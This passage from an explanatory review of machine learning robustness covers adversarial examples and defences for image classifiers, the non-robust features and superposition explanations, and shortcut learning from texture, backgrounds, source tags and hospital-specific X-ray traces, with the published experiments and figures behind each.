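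Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps like Goodfellow's and pulls the picture back inside the permitted range after each one. To test whether PGD comes close to the worst case, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of pictures. The final losses for each picture were nearly the same. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but they did not prove this or rule out other kinds of attack.

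| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 87.3% |
| One step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, on examples made for a separately trained copy | 64.2% |

The same network reached 95.2% on clean pictures after ordinary training, so the protection lowered accuracy on them by about eight points. Training also took much more computation, since every update needed seven extra gradient calculations to make the adversarial examples. Small networks could not learn the task and gave every picture the same label.

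### Defences that only appeared to work

Many other defences reported better results. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018. All nine papers claimed protection against an attacker who knows the network's design and weights. Seven defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. Their attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set on the size of the change to the input.

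The standard attacks use the gradient to decide how to alter each pixel. Some defences passed the picture through a cleaning step that had no usable gradient, and others transformed it at random. These attacks then failed, but the adversarial examples still existed. Athalye and colleagues got around a cleaning step by running it normally to get the prediction and treating it as if it did nothing when they calculated the gradient. They got around random transformations by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

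Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training remained effective under attack, with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The method does not hide the gradient, and Mądry and colleagues had already tested it for the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. One sign is that an attack sometimes fails even when it can change the picture without limit. Such an attack could turn every picture plain grey, so any failure means that the attack is not working properly and the test is too easy.

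The result exposed an imbalance in how researchers test defences. One successful attack breaks a defence, but its makers, who usually test it themselves, have to show that no attack can succeed. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) responded with *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that tests every model with the same collection of attacks, called AutoAttack. They also invite outsiders to design attacks against particular models, since developers could otherwise tune their defences to AutoAttack. A model's score is its robust accuracy, the share of test pictures it still classifies correctly under attack, which a better attack can only lower.

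### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples arise because networks respond to real patterns in the data that help predict the label but that people cannot see. Most early explanations had treated adversarial examples as a defect in the network.

In their definition, a feature f is any number that one can calculate from a picture. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

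E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is robust if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst permitted change:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, and an attacker can reverse the non-robust ones.

To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost every label looks wrong. For each CIFAR-10 picture, they picked a target class, altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and gave it that label. A picture that plainly shows a cat might be labelled "dog". They then trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on the unaltered test set.

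When the team picked the target classes at random, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. It should have learned nothing useful if the adversarial changes were meaningless noise. In a harder version, every class had a fixed target, so all cats might be labeled "dog". The visible shapes then consistently pointed to the wrong label, and a network that relied on them would have called the cats in the test set dogs. The new network still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly.

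In the reverse experiment, the team rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a fairly robust network. The account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since separate networks trained on similar data are likely to learn the same non-robust features. Transferred examples most often fooled the network designs that had learned best from the mislabelled pictures.

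These experiments are strong evidence that non-robust features exist and that networks use them, but they do not show that every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues themselves mention examples, built by another researcher, that exploit no non-robust features and from which a new network learns nothing. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and argues that the 2019 theory leaves them out.

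### Superposition as a rival account

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause in how networks store information. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has neurons. This is possible because most features are absent from most pictures, but it makes the features overlap, so activating one also activates others slightly. The overlap causes little error on normal pictures. But an attacker can activate many features by a small amount each, and the overlaps add up to a large error in the feature that matters for the classification. Goodfellow's explanation adds up small changes to pixels in much the same way.

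Gorton and Lewis tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in toy models trained to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then recover them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and the models became more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability at one arrangement of the features. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

Adversarially trained versions of a real network, ResNet-18, showed less superposition by an indirect measure. Gorton and Lewis could not test whether changing superposition changes robustness, because nobody knows how to change superposition directly in a network of this kind. They also expected attacks to activate more features. In the network's last stage, a PGD attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, but the one-step attack raised it only to 128.

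The superposition and non-robust-features accounts of adversarial examples are partly compatible. Gorton and Lewis explain the mislabelled-pictures experiment by saying that adversarial changes contain mixtures of features that are useful in themselves. The accounts seem to lead to different predictions about a network with enough room to store every feature separately. Such a network should be hard to fool if superposition is the main cause, but if non-robust features in the data are the main cause, it would still learn them and be vulnerable. No one has been able to test this on a realistic network.

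### Defended models in 2026

RobustBench scores on CIFAR-10 rose from 59.5% for a model from 2019 to 66.6% for the leader in June 2021. These scores measure accuracy under AutoAttack, with each pixel changed by at most 8/255. Mądry and colleagues measured their 45.8% under the same limit, but with their own attack.

In July 2026, Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The newest dated from 2024, which may mean that many researchers have moved on to other problems. These are the most robust models on three of the tests (CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes):

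| Test and largest change per pixel value | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on clean pictures | Best ordinary model on clean pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The CIFAR-10 score of 75.3% needs some caution, because a figure caption in the same paper puts the highest robust accuracy at 64%. The caption must be wrong, since four models were already above 64% on the June 2021 leaderboard, which *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) reproduces. That leaderboard is too old to confirm the 75.3%, but the score fits the trend.

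Comparing a defended model with the best ordinary one exaggerates how much accuracy is lost to the defence, since the two often have different designs. Bunzel therefore also compared models of the same design. On ImageNet, where he found an exact match for all 30 models, the defended ones were on average 8.5 points less accurate on clean pictures. On CIFAR-10 the average gap was 7.6 points, but more than half of those comparisons used designs that were only similar. Both explanations of adversarial examples suggest that some accuracy will be lost, because a robust network has to give up useful features according to one and storage space according to the other.

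### Whether tiny pixel changes are a realistic threat

Some critics doubt that these scores measure a practical danger. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that even simple methods detect AutoAttack's changes of 8/255 so easily that the attacks would almost never succeed in practice. It also finds that AutoAttack becomes less effective as image resolution rises, and CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide.

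AutoAttack is not designed to evade detectors, which weakens the point about detection. Even an attack that ignores a detector can get past it, as happened with the one detector among the seven methods that Athalye and colleagues overcame. It missed adversarial examples that the network misclassified with high confidence.

The better objection is that attacks are usually too rare to justify the defence. An ordinary CIFAR-10 model might get 99.5% of clean pictures right and every attacked picture wrong, while the best defended model gets 93.6% of clean pictures and 75.3% of attacked ones right. The defended model then makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers have altered more than about 7% of the pictures. For ImageNet the threshold is about 16%. Few hospitals or car makers face attacks that often. The defence could still be worthwhile where a single successful attack does great harm,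 as at a border checkpoint, but an attacker there has little reason to keep the changes invisible. Athalye and colleagues point out that adversarial training against small pixel changes gives only limited protection against other kinds of change.

For most users, ordinary blur and noise are a more pressing concern than adversarial changes to images. The 2013 discovery matters mainly because it showed that networks could match people's answers on a test set while relying on patterns that people cannot see. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) also lists speech recognition and natural language processing among the affected fields, and large language models have proved vulnerable to crafted inputs too.

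## Texture, backgrounds and other shortcuts

Some patterns that classifiers rely on are visible to people, unlike the non-robust features behind many adversarial examples. They include an animal's fur, the grass under a cow and a caption in the corner of a photograph, none of which people treat as defining the object. A rule based on such a pattern can score very well on the usual test set but fail elsewhere, and it is then called a shortcut.

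### A cat with elephant skin

CNNs could still classify pictures with scrambled shapes, but they did badly on sketches, which have shape and no texture. This conflicted with the common view in 2018 that CNNs recognize objects by their shape, with early layers detecting edges, later layers combining them into wheels and windows, and the last layers putting together a car. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested CNNs on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

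The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, from 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck, and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or a mass of bottles. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly. They then combined objects and textures using style transfer, which adjusts an image's pixels until a CNN's internal responses to it match the responses to the object picture in layout and the responses to the texture picture in overall statistics. The result might be a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these pictures.

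Ten people saw each picture for less than a third of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of the 16 categories. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The networks classified the same pictures. The score is the share of shape-based answers among those that matched either cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

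| Who classified the pictures | Shape bias |
| --- | --- |
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

ResNet-50 classified the cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant, with 64% confidence.

The formula leaves out the many answers that matched neither cue. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) ran nearly the same test on their own ResNet-50, which chose the shape in 11.7% of cases and the texture in 48.4%. That gives a shape bias of 19.5%, but in the remaining 40% of cases the network chose some third category. Shape-bias figures therefore describe what a network does when the cues conflict and it recognizes one of them. They don't measure how much shape contributes to classifying an ordinary photograph, where the cues agree.

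Geirhos and colleagues had also tested the networks on simpler pictures, where they did much worse than people on black silhouettes and worse still on line drawings. But the training data contained no line drawings, so distribution shift alone could explain the failure. The conflict pictures are the better test because they still look roughly like photographs.

### Training on stylized pictures

If a network can classify ImageNet's photographs by texture alone, training does little to make it learn anything else. To remove the texture cue, Geirhos and colleagues rendered every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of about 79,000. This mostly preserved the shapes but replaced the original textures with brushwork unrelated to the category. They used a different style-transfer method from the one used for the conflict pictures, so that a network could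 not do well on the test just by learning one method's peculiarities.

A ResNet-50 trained on the stylized pictures had a shape bias of 81%, up from 22%, with no change to its design.

To check that the repainting had removed the texture cue, the team used BagNets, variants of ResNet-50 that examine only small patches and cannot combine them into a larger shape. The version limited to 9-by-9-pixel patches reached a top-5 accuracy of 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet. When trained and tested on stylized pictures, it reached only 10.0%, while the full ResNet-50 reached 79.0%.

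The network trained on stylized pictures scored 82.6% on ordinary ones, while the network trained on ordinary pictures scored only 16.4% on stylized ones.

A network trained only on stylized pictures classified 60.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly on its first guess, compared with 76.1% for one trained on the ordinary photographs. Training on both collections raised accuracy to 74.6%, and further training on ordinary photographs raised it to 76.7%. Even without that further training, the network trained on both reduced the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 69.3, although it had seen none of those corruptions in training. In an earlier study by the same group, by contrast, training on one kind of noise had not helped with another.

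Geirhos and colleagues attribute the network's robustness to image distortions to its reliance on shape, because rain or noise disturbs a texture more than an outline. This is plausible, but their experiment cannot settle it, since thousands of painting styles also make the training data far more varied, which might help by itself. The network trained only on stylized pictures was also more sensitive to blur than the one trained on ordinary pictures.

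### Data or architecture

CNNs can learn to use shape even though their filters cover only small patches, so their design does not make texture bias inevitable. Hermann and colleagues tested this by training AlexNet and ResNet-50 directly on pictures with conflicting cues, sometimes with the shape as the correct label and sometimes with the texture. The cleanest comparison used large letters made up of small copies of another letter, because there the two tasks are equally solvable. Both networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

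The training recipe mattered much more. Augmentation means altering the training pictures at random to add variety, and the standard recipe for ImageNet cuts a random piece out of each picture, sometimes as little as 8% of its area. A small piece of a cat has fur in it but rarely the outline of a cat. When Hermann and colleagues used central crops instead, the shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. They then went back to random crops and added other changes one by one:

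| Training recipe (each row adds to the one above) | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on sketches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard recipe | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| More frequent changes | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
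| Longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Changing the architecture or training objective had smaller effects, and no such change alone produced a network that chose shape over texture most of the time. Networks that use attention, the mechanism behind language models, instead of convolution had about the same texture bias as ordinary CNNs. Architectures that were more accurate on ImageNet generally had somewhat less texture bias.

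The results in the last rows of the table come with a loss of about five points of accuracy on ImageNet. Texture helps on ImageNet, where the categories include so many dog breeds that a network often has to separate animals of nearly the same shape by their coats. Whether texture counts as a shortcut therefore depends on where someone wants to use the network. Hermann and colleagues also found that they could extract more information about shape from a network's later layers than its answers reflected, so the network did not use everything it had learned about shape.

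### Animals in unfamiliar places

Biologists leave camera traps in the wild to take a picture whenever something warm or moving passes. These cameras suit the study of backgrounds because each one stays in place and no photographer frames the shot. For *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona collected 57,868 pictures from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They used pictures from ten of the locations to train a CNN to recognize 15 kinds of animal, then tested it on pictures taken at those ten locations on other days and on pictures from nine new locations.

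| Input | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The error more than doubled at new locations, although all of them were in the same region and had broadly the same mix of species.

The experiment is strong evidence that the classifier depended on the locations in its training pictures, but weaker evidence that it used the background in particular. Cropping away most of the background (second row) halved the gap in percentage points, but the error at new locations was still 2.4 times the error at familiar ones, compared with 2.2 times for whole pictures. A rectangular crop leaves some background in, and the locations also differ in lighting, camera type and viewing angle.

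The same paper illustrates the problem more simply with hand-picked examples. A commercial image-labelling service labelled cows in an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a picture of a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water and seashore but no animal.

In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) proposed that biologists use a general detector to find any animal, then train a classifier for each new region on a smaller set of local labels. This approach requires some labelling in every region, but it doesn't depend on one classifier working everywhere.

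### A caption, a border and some snow

Around 1900, a horse called Hans seemed to understand people's questions because he could read their faces. He failed when he could not see their faces. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that machine learning researchers now use the term "Clever Hans behaviour" when a model solves a task with unintended cues.

In one of the best-known cases, a classifier learned to identify horses by a small tag naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, carry this tag. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied the classifier using layer-wise relevance propagation. This method traces a prediction backwards through a model and divides its score among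 the pixels. For tagged horse pictures, most of the score came from the corner with the tag. The team confirmed this by editing the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

This classifier was an older kind of model based on Fisher vectors, not a neural network. A deep network trained on the same photographs relied on the horse and rider, and its output hardly changed when the tag was removed.

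But the deep network also used a shortcut. It accepted only square pictures, so the software filled in the borders of the others. The filling around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat that as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the method of filling strongly affected its predictions. The researchers had missed this when they looked through the relevance maps by hand, and found it only after a program grouped the maps of a whole class by similarity.

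The husky and wolf classifier is an even more famous example, but it shows less about networks than people often assume. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. They used just 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and the classifier learned to call anything on snow a wolf.

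Twenty-seven graduate students with training in machine learning saw ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of them correct. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 suggested that it might be using the snow. After they saw explanations marking the parts of each picture that led to the prediction, only three trusted it, and 25 mentioned the snow. The study is small, but it suggests that even trained people can miss a classifier's shortcut when they see only its predictions.

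### Why training finds shortcuts

Suppose the background matches the label (grass for cows, sand for camels) in 95% of a collection of cow and camel pictures. A rule based only on the background would be right for 95% of the pictures but wrong for every picture where the background doesn't match. Its overall accuracy on a test set from the same source would also be about 95%, which would not reveal that it fails on all the mismatched pictures.

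Now suppose the network could also learn a shape rule that is right in 90% of pictures on any background. If each rule states its confidence honestly, the average cross-entropy losses are

background: −0.95 × log 0.95 − 0.05 × log 0.05 ≈ 0.20

shape: −0.90 × log 0.90 − 0.10 × log 0.10 ≈ 0.33

Training lowers the loss, so it favours the background, which is the more reliable cue in the training data. Using both cues lowers the loss further, but even the best possible classifier for this data gets every picture with a misleading background wrong. Take a cow on sand whose shape the network recognizes correctly. If the two cues err independently, the background gives odds of 19 to 1 for "camel" and the shape gives odds of 9 to 1 for "cow". The best classifier therefore answers "camel", with a confidence of 19/(19 + 9), or 68%. A smarter learner would give the same answer, because it is the more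 probable one given the training data.

In this example the shortcut is also the more reliable cue, but Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) showed in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that networks can rely too heavily on a less reliable one. They made artificial data with two hidden features, a core feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that agreed 85% of the time. They then made the shortcut easier to extract by scaling it up to 64 times the strength of the core feature. Networks relied on it far more than the best possible classifier would. Adding layers increased the effect. Purely linear models showed little of it, but a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

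A factor of 64 is extreme, so their experiment with pictures is better evidence. Each picture contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape carried one of the two features. When the shortcut shape was larger, a ResNet-18 relied on it too heavily, even when it was the less reliable predictor. Backgrounds and textures usually cover many pixels, which may be one reason networks learn them so readily.

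More data does not automatically help. Geirhos and colleagues point out in their 2020 paper on shortcut learning that a larger dataset usually repeats the same systematic links, such as the one between cows and grass, where cows spend most of their time. They also describe laboratory rats that seemed surprisingly good at distinguishing colours in a maze but were actually smelling the paint.

### Training for the worst group

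If the average hides the failures, one remedy is to stop training on the average. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided the training data into groups, one for each combination of label and suspected shortcut. With cows and camels there would be four: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. Their method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), solves

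min over θ of max over g of E_g [ L(θ, x, y) ]

where E_g is the average over the pictures x and labels y in group g, L is the loss and θ stands for the network's weights. Adversarial training has the same form, except that its maximum runs over changes to a picture instead of over groups.

The objective is useful because the average loss on any mixture of the groups cannot exceed the loss on the worst group. The worst-group loss would therefore still be an upper limit on the average loss for a hospital or car maker whose mixture was quite different from the developers', provided that the pictures within each group stayed the same.

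Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, standard settings | 97.3% | 60.0% |
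| Group DRO, standard settings | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty on large weights | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% |

With standard settings, group DRO helped on Waterbirds but not on a second task, telling blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, where accuracy on the worst group stayed at 41.1%. A large network can memorize its whole training set, including the 56 waterbirds shown on land. The loss is then close to zero in every group, which leaves group DRO almost nothing to improve. A strong penalty on large weights, or stopping training early, prevents the network from memorizing everything. The network then makes some errors on the training set, and group DRO keeps them from concentrating in the rare groups. On the hair task, the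 penalty raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 86.7%.

The drawback is that every training picture needs a group label as well as an ordinary one, though pictures classified after training do not. Somebody must suspect the shortcut in advance and then label thousands of pictures for it. That is feasible for grass and sand, but nobody would have thought to label the horse pictures by their source tags or the aeroplane pictures by the filling at their borders.

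### Specialized methods against ordinary training

Researchers also developed many methods for a related problem called domain generalization, in which a classifier is trained on data from several known sources, or domains, and must work on a new one. In Beery and colleagues' data, for example, each camera location can serve as a domain. Some methods train the network to produce internal features that are similar across the training domains, in the hope that these features will also work in a new one.

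Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, suspected that many comparisons in this field were unfair, because papers often did not say how researchers had tuned each method's settings. Tuning on the new domain would use the test answers. They therefore ran nine algorithms on seven datasets under identical conditions, holding out one domain at a time and giving every algorithm the same number of random settings to try. They repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

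Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the unseen domains, and the eight specialized methods ranged from 65.5% (group DRO) to 67.2%. On the camera-trap pictures, ordinary training reached 47.2%, group DRO 47.0% and the best method 49.3%. Ordinary training also beat the best previously published result on each of the four datasets the paper compares. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning. Much of the progress reported before 2020 may have come from weak baselines, though they do not claim the other methods are useless, and some might improve with further work.

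Group DRO's good results on Waterbirds are consistent with this, because the test data there contained the same four groups as the training data in different proportions, which is the case the method covers. Its upper limit on the loss doesn't apply to a new camera location, which is not a mixture of the old ones. When the researchers tuned the nine algorithms without access to pictures from the unseen camera locations, each algorithm classified fewer than half of those pictures correctly. *WildIng* (2026) combines the dataset with pictures from the African savanna to test how well a wildlife model performs when the continent changes.

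### Shortcuts in language and in newer vision models

Models can learn shortcuts from text as well. Sagawa and colleagues also tested BERT, an early language model from Google, on deciding whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The people who wrote the contradictions for the dataset often used words such as "never" and "nothing", so a model could score well by looking for negations. BERT was right on 82.5% of pairs overall but on only 65.7% in the worst combination of label and wording. Group DRO with early stopping raised accuracy in the worst combination to 77.7% and lowered average accuracy by about one point.

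The conflict pictures of 2018 did not show how much texture matters in real photographs. Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, reported that accuracy differed by up to 66% between pictures with the texture that a network most associates with their category and pictures with other textures. They also examined ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that networks confidently misclassify, and found that more than 90% had a texture not typical of their true category.

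These figures probably overstate the role of texture in the network's mistakes. The team decided which texture a photograph contained by comparing the network's output for it with the outputs for pure texture pictures. If a network mistakes a photograph for a honeycomb, this method will tend to find a honeycomb-like texture in it, whatever caused the mistake. The correlation between misclassified pictures and mismatched textures is therefore partly a product of the method. People who chose among four textures agreed with the method in 61% of cases, well above the 25% expected from guessing but not enough to rule out this problem.

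Better-controlled evidence concerns the invisible traces that a camera, its settings and the software that saves a picture leave in the pixels. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Invisible Shortcuts* that modern vision encoders, the networks that turn pictures into embeddings, pick up these traces because the traces help predict what a picture shows. In a large web collection of the kind used to train CLIP-style models, for example, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

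Researchers recompressed ImageNet's training pictures with 22 different JPEG settings. They assigned one setting to each category and varied how often the category's pictures received it. As the link between category and setting grew stronger, the trained networks became less accurate on the original test pictures and more accurate on test pictures compressed in the same way, because they had learned to use the compression as a clue. The networks also became better at detecting other traces, such as the make of the camera, though the researchers had not tied those to the categories.

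The team then trained small CLIP-style models on three subsets of the web collection, each with 6.4 million pictures. This time they selected unaltered pictures so that the link between camera data and subject was stronger or weaker than usual. The stronger the link, the more the camera traces interfered with recognizing the subject. Much of CLIP's robustness comes from its varied training data, but a model can still learn shortcuts from the natural links in that data.

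The remedies resemble those for texture. Randomly changing the colours of training images, blurring them and converting them to grey greatly reduced the sensitivity to camera traces. DINOv2, which uses this combination, is among the least sensitive of the large models. For models that were already trained, Stojnić and colleagues added one extra layer and trained it to prevent a second network from predicting the JPEG settings. This made models including CLIP and DINOv2 less sensitive, even to traces that the team had not targeted. Removing the traces is not always desirable, however, because they also help some encoders tell generated pictures from real photographs.

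## The pneumonia detector that recognized the hospital

X-ray images carry traces of the machine that took them, and hospitals differ in how ill their patients are. A network trained on X-rays from several hospitals can therefore raise its score by identifying where an image came from, without getting better at detecting disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found strong evidence that a pneumonia detector did this, which raised its score on the standard test, where the new patients came from the same hospitals.

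### Three hospital systems

The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems.

| Hospital system | X-rays | Showing pneumonia | Average age of patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1,353 (1.2%) | 47 |
| Mount Sinai, New York | 42,396 | 14,515 (34.2%) | 63 |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 39 (1.0%) | 50 |

Zech and colleagues copied the design of CheXNet, a CNN whose developers had announced "radiologist-level" detection of pneumonia in 2017. They trained one version on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and set aside a fifth of the patients at each hospital for testing. Internal tests use new patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data, while external tests use patients from other hospitals. They used the Indiana images only for external tests. The table gives the AUC for each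 test.

| Training data | Internal test | External tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai 0.695, Indiana 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH 0.717, Indiana 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | Indiana 0.815 |

The AUC was lower in all five external comparisons, but only three of the drops were statistically significant: NIH to Mount Sinai, Mount Sinai to NIH, and the joint network at Indiana. The other two also involved Indiana. Indiana had only 39 positive X-rays, and the 95% confidence interval for the NIH network there ran from 0.64 to 0.81. Zech and colleagues acknowledge that this may have been too few positive X-rays to detect a real drop.

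The joint network's drop from 0.931 to 0.815 would matter a good deal in a screening programme. If a hospital sets the alarm threshold low enough to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the network raises false alarms for 29% of patients without pneumonia on the internal test and for 77% at Indiana.

The joint network had an internal AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test patients from both hospitals, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. The networks trained on a single hospital did about as well on their own patients (0.802 and 0.750), so training on both hospitals had not made the network better at either one.

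### Ranking patients by hospital alone

This happens because the AUC is calculated from pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. A rule could ignore the image and give every Mount Sinai patient the same high score and every NIH patient the same low one. Two patients from the same hospital would then tie, and a tie counts as half a correct ranking.

In the full dataset, 15,868 X-rays from the two hospitals show pneumonia, and 91.5% of these come from Mount Sinai. Of the 138,648 that do not show it, only 20.1% come from Mount Sinai. Multiplying these shares gives the mixture of pairs:

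| X-ray with pneumonia | X-ray without pneumonia | Share of pairs | Score of the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.1% | 1 |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.4% | ½ |
| NIH | NIH | 6.8% | ½ |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | 0 |

AUC = 0.731 + ½ × (0.184 + 0.068) ≈ 0.857

Zech and colleagues report an AUC of 0.861 for the same rule on their test set, where the proportions differ slightly. The rule uses no information about the lungs, yet its AUC is higher than either single-hospital network achieved on patients from the hospital where it was trained.

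The table also shows that the joint network's 0.931 came mostly from pairs that mix the two hospitals. About a quarter of the pairs come from a single hospital, and on those the network scores 0.805 or 0.733, depending on the hospital. To reach 0.931 overall, it must rank roughly 98% of the mixed pairs correctly. Some of that could be real skill, because patients at Mount Sinai were sicker. But knowing the hospital doesn't help a doctor at Mount Sinai tell which patients have pneumonia, because they are all at the same hospital.

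This requires a network to tell the hospitals apart, so the team trained a separate CNN to do that. It correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH test images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.6% of Indiana's. One clue was a small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Hiding the token would not have solved the problem. In a sample of 100 NIH images, each divided into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The researchers suspected that differences in how the hospitals take, process and compress their images explained this.

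Even a network trained for a single hospital could use such clues. Another CNN classified 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai by whether they came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department, and made no mistakes. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% compared with 32.8%. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they checked the images by hand.

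### Changing how common pneumonia was

If a network can identify the hospital from an image, the image must contain that information, but the pneumonia detector may not have used it. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built five artificial groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and it was equally common in men and women. The groups differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

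The column for the hospital-only rule applies the calculation above to each group.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Hospital-only rule | Network, internal test | Network, Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

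The internal AUC rose whenever the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, whichever hospital had more pneumonia, and none of the gain carried over to Indiana. A network that ignored the hospital should have scored about the same on every internal test.

This is much better evidence of cause and effect than the original comparison. NIH and Mount Sinai differ in their machines, patients and labelling, and any of these might explain why a network does badly when moved from one to the other. Those differences were present in all the artificial groups, and the researchers set how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. When they removed the link, the gap between the internal and external scores almost disappeared.

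In the experiment's two most extreme groups, 990 of the 1,000 pneumonia cases come from one hospital, so the network trains on hardly any from the other. That could lower its scores at Indiana even if it learned no shortcut. Those scores are also imprecise, with an interval of 0.55 to 0.73 around the lowest. The rise on the internal tests is therefore better established than the fall at Indiana.

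### Labels and patients

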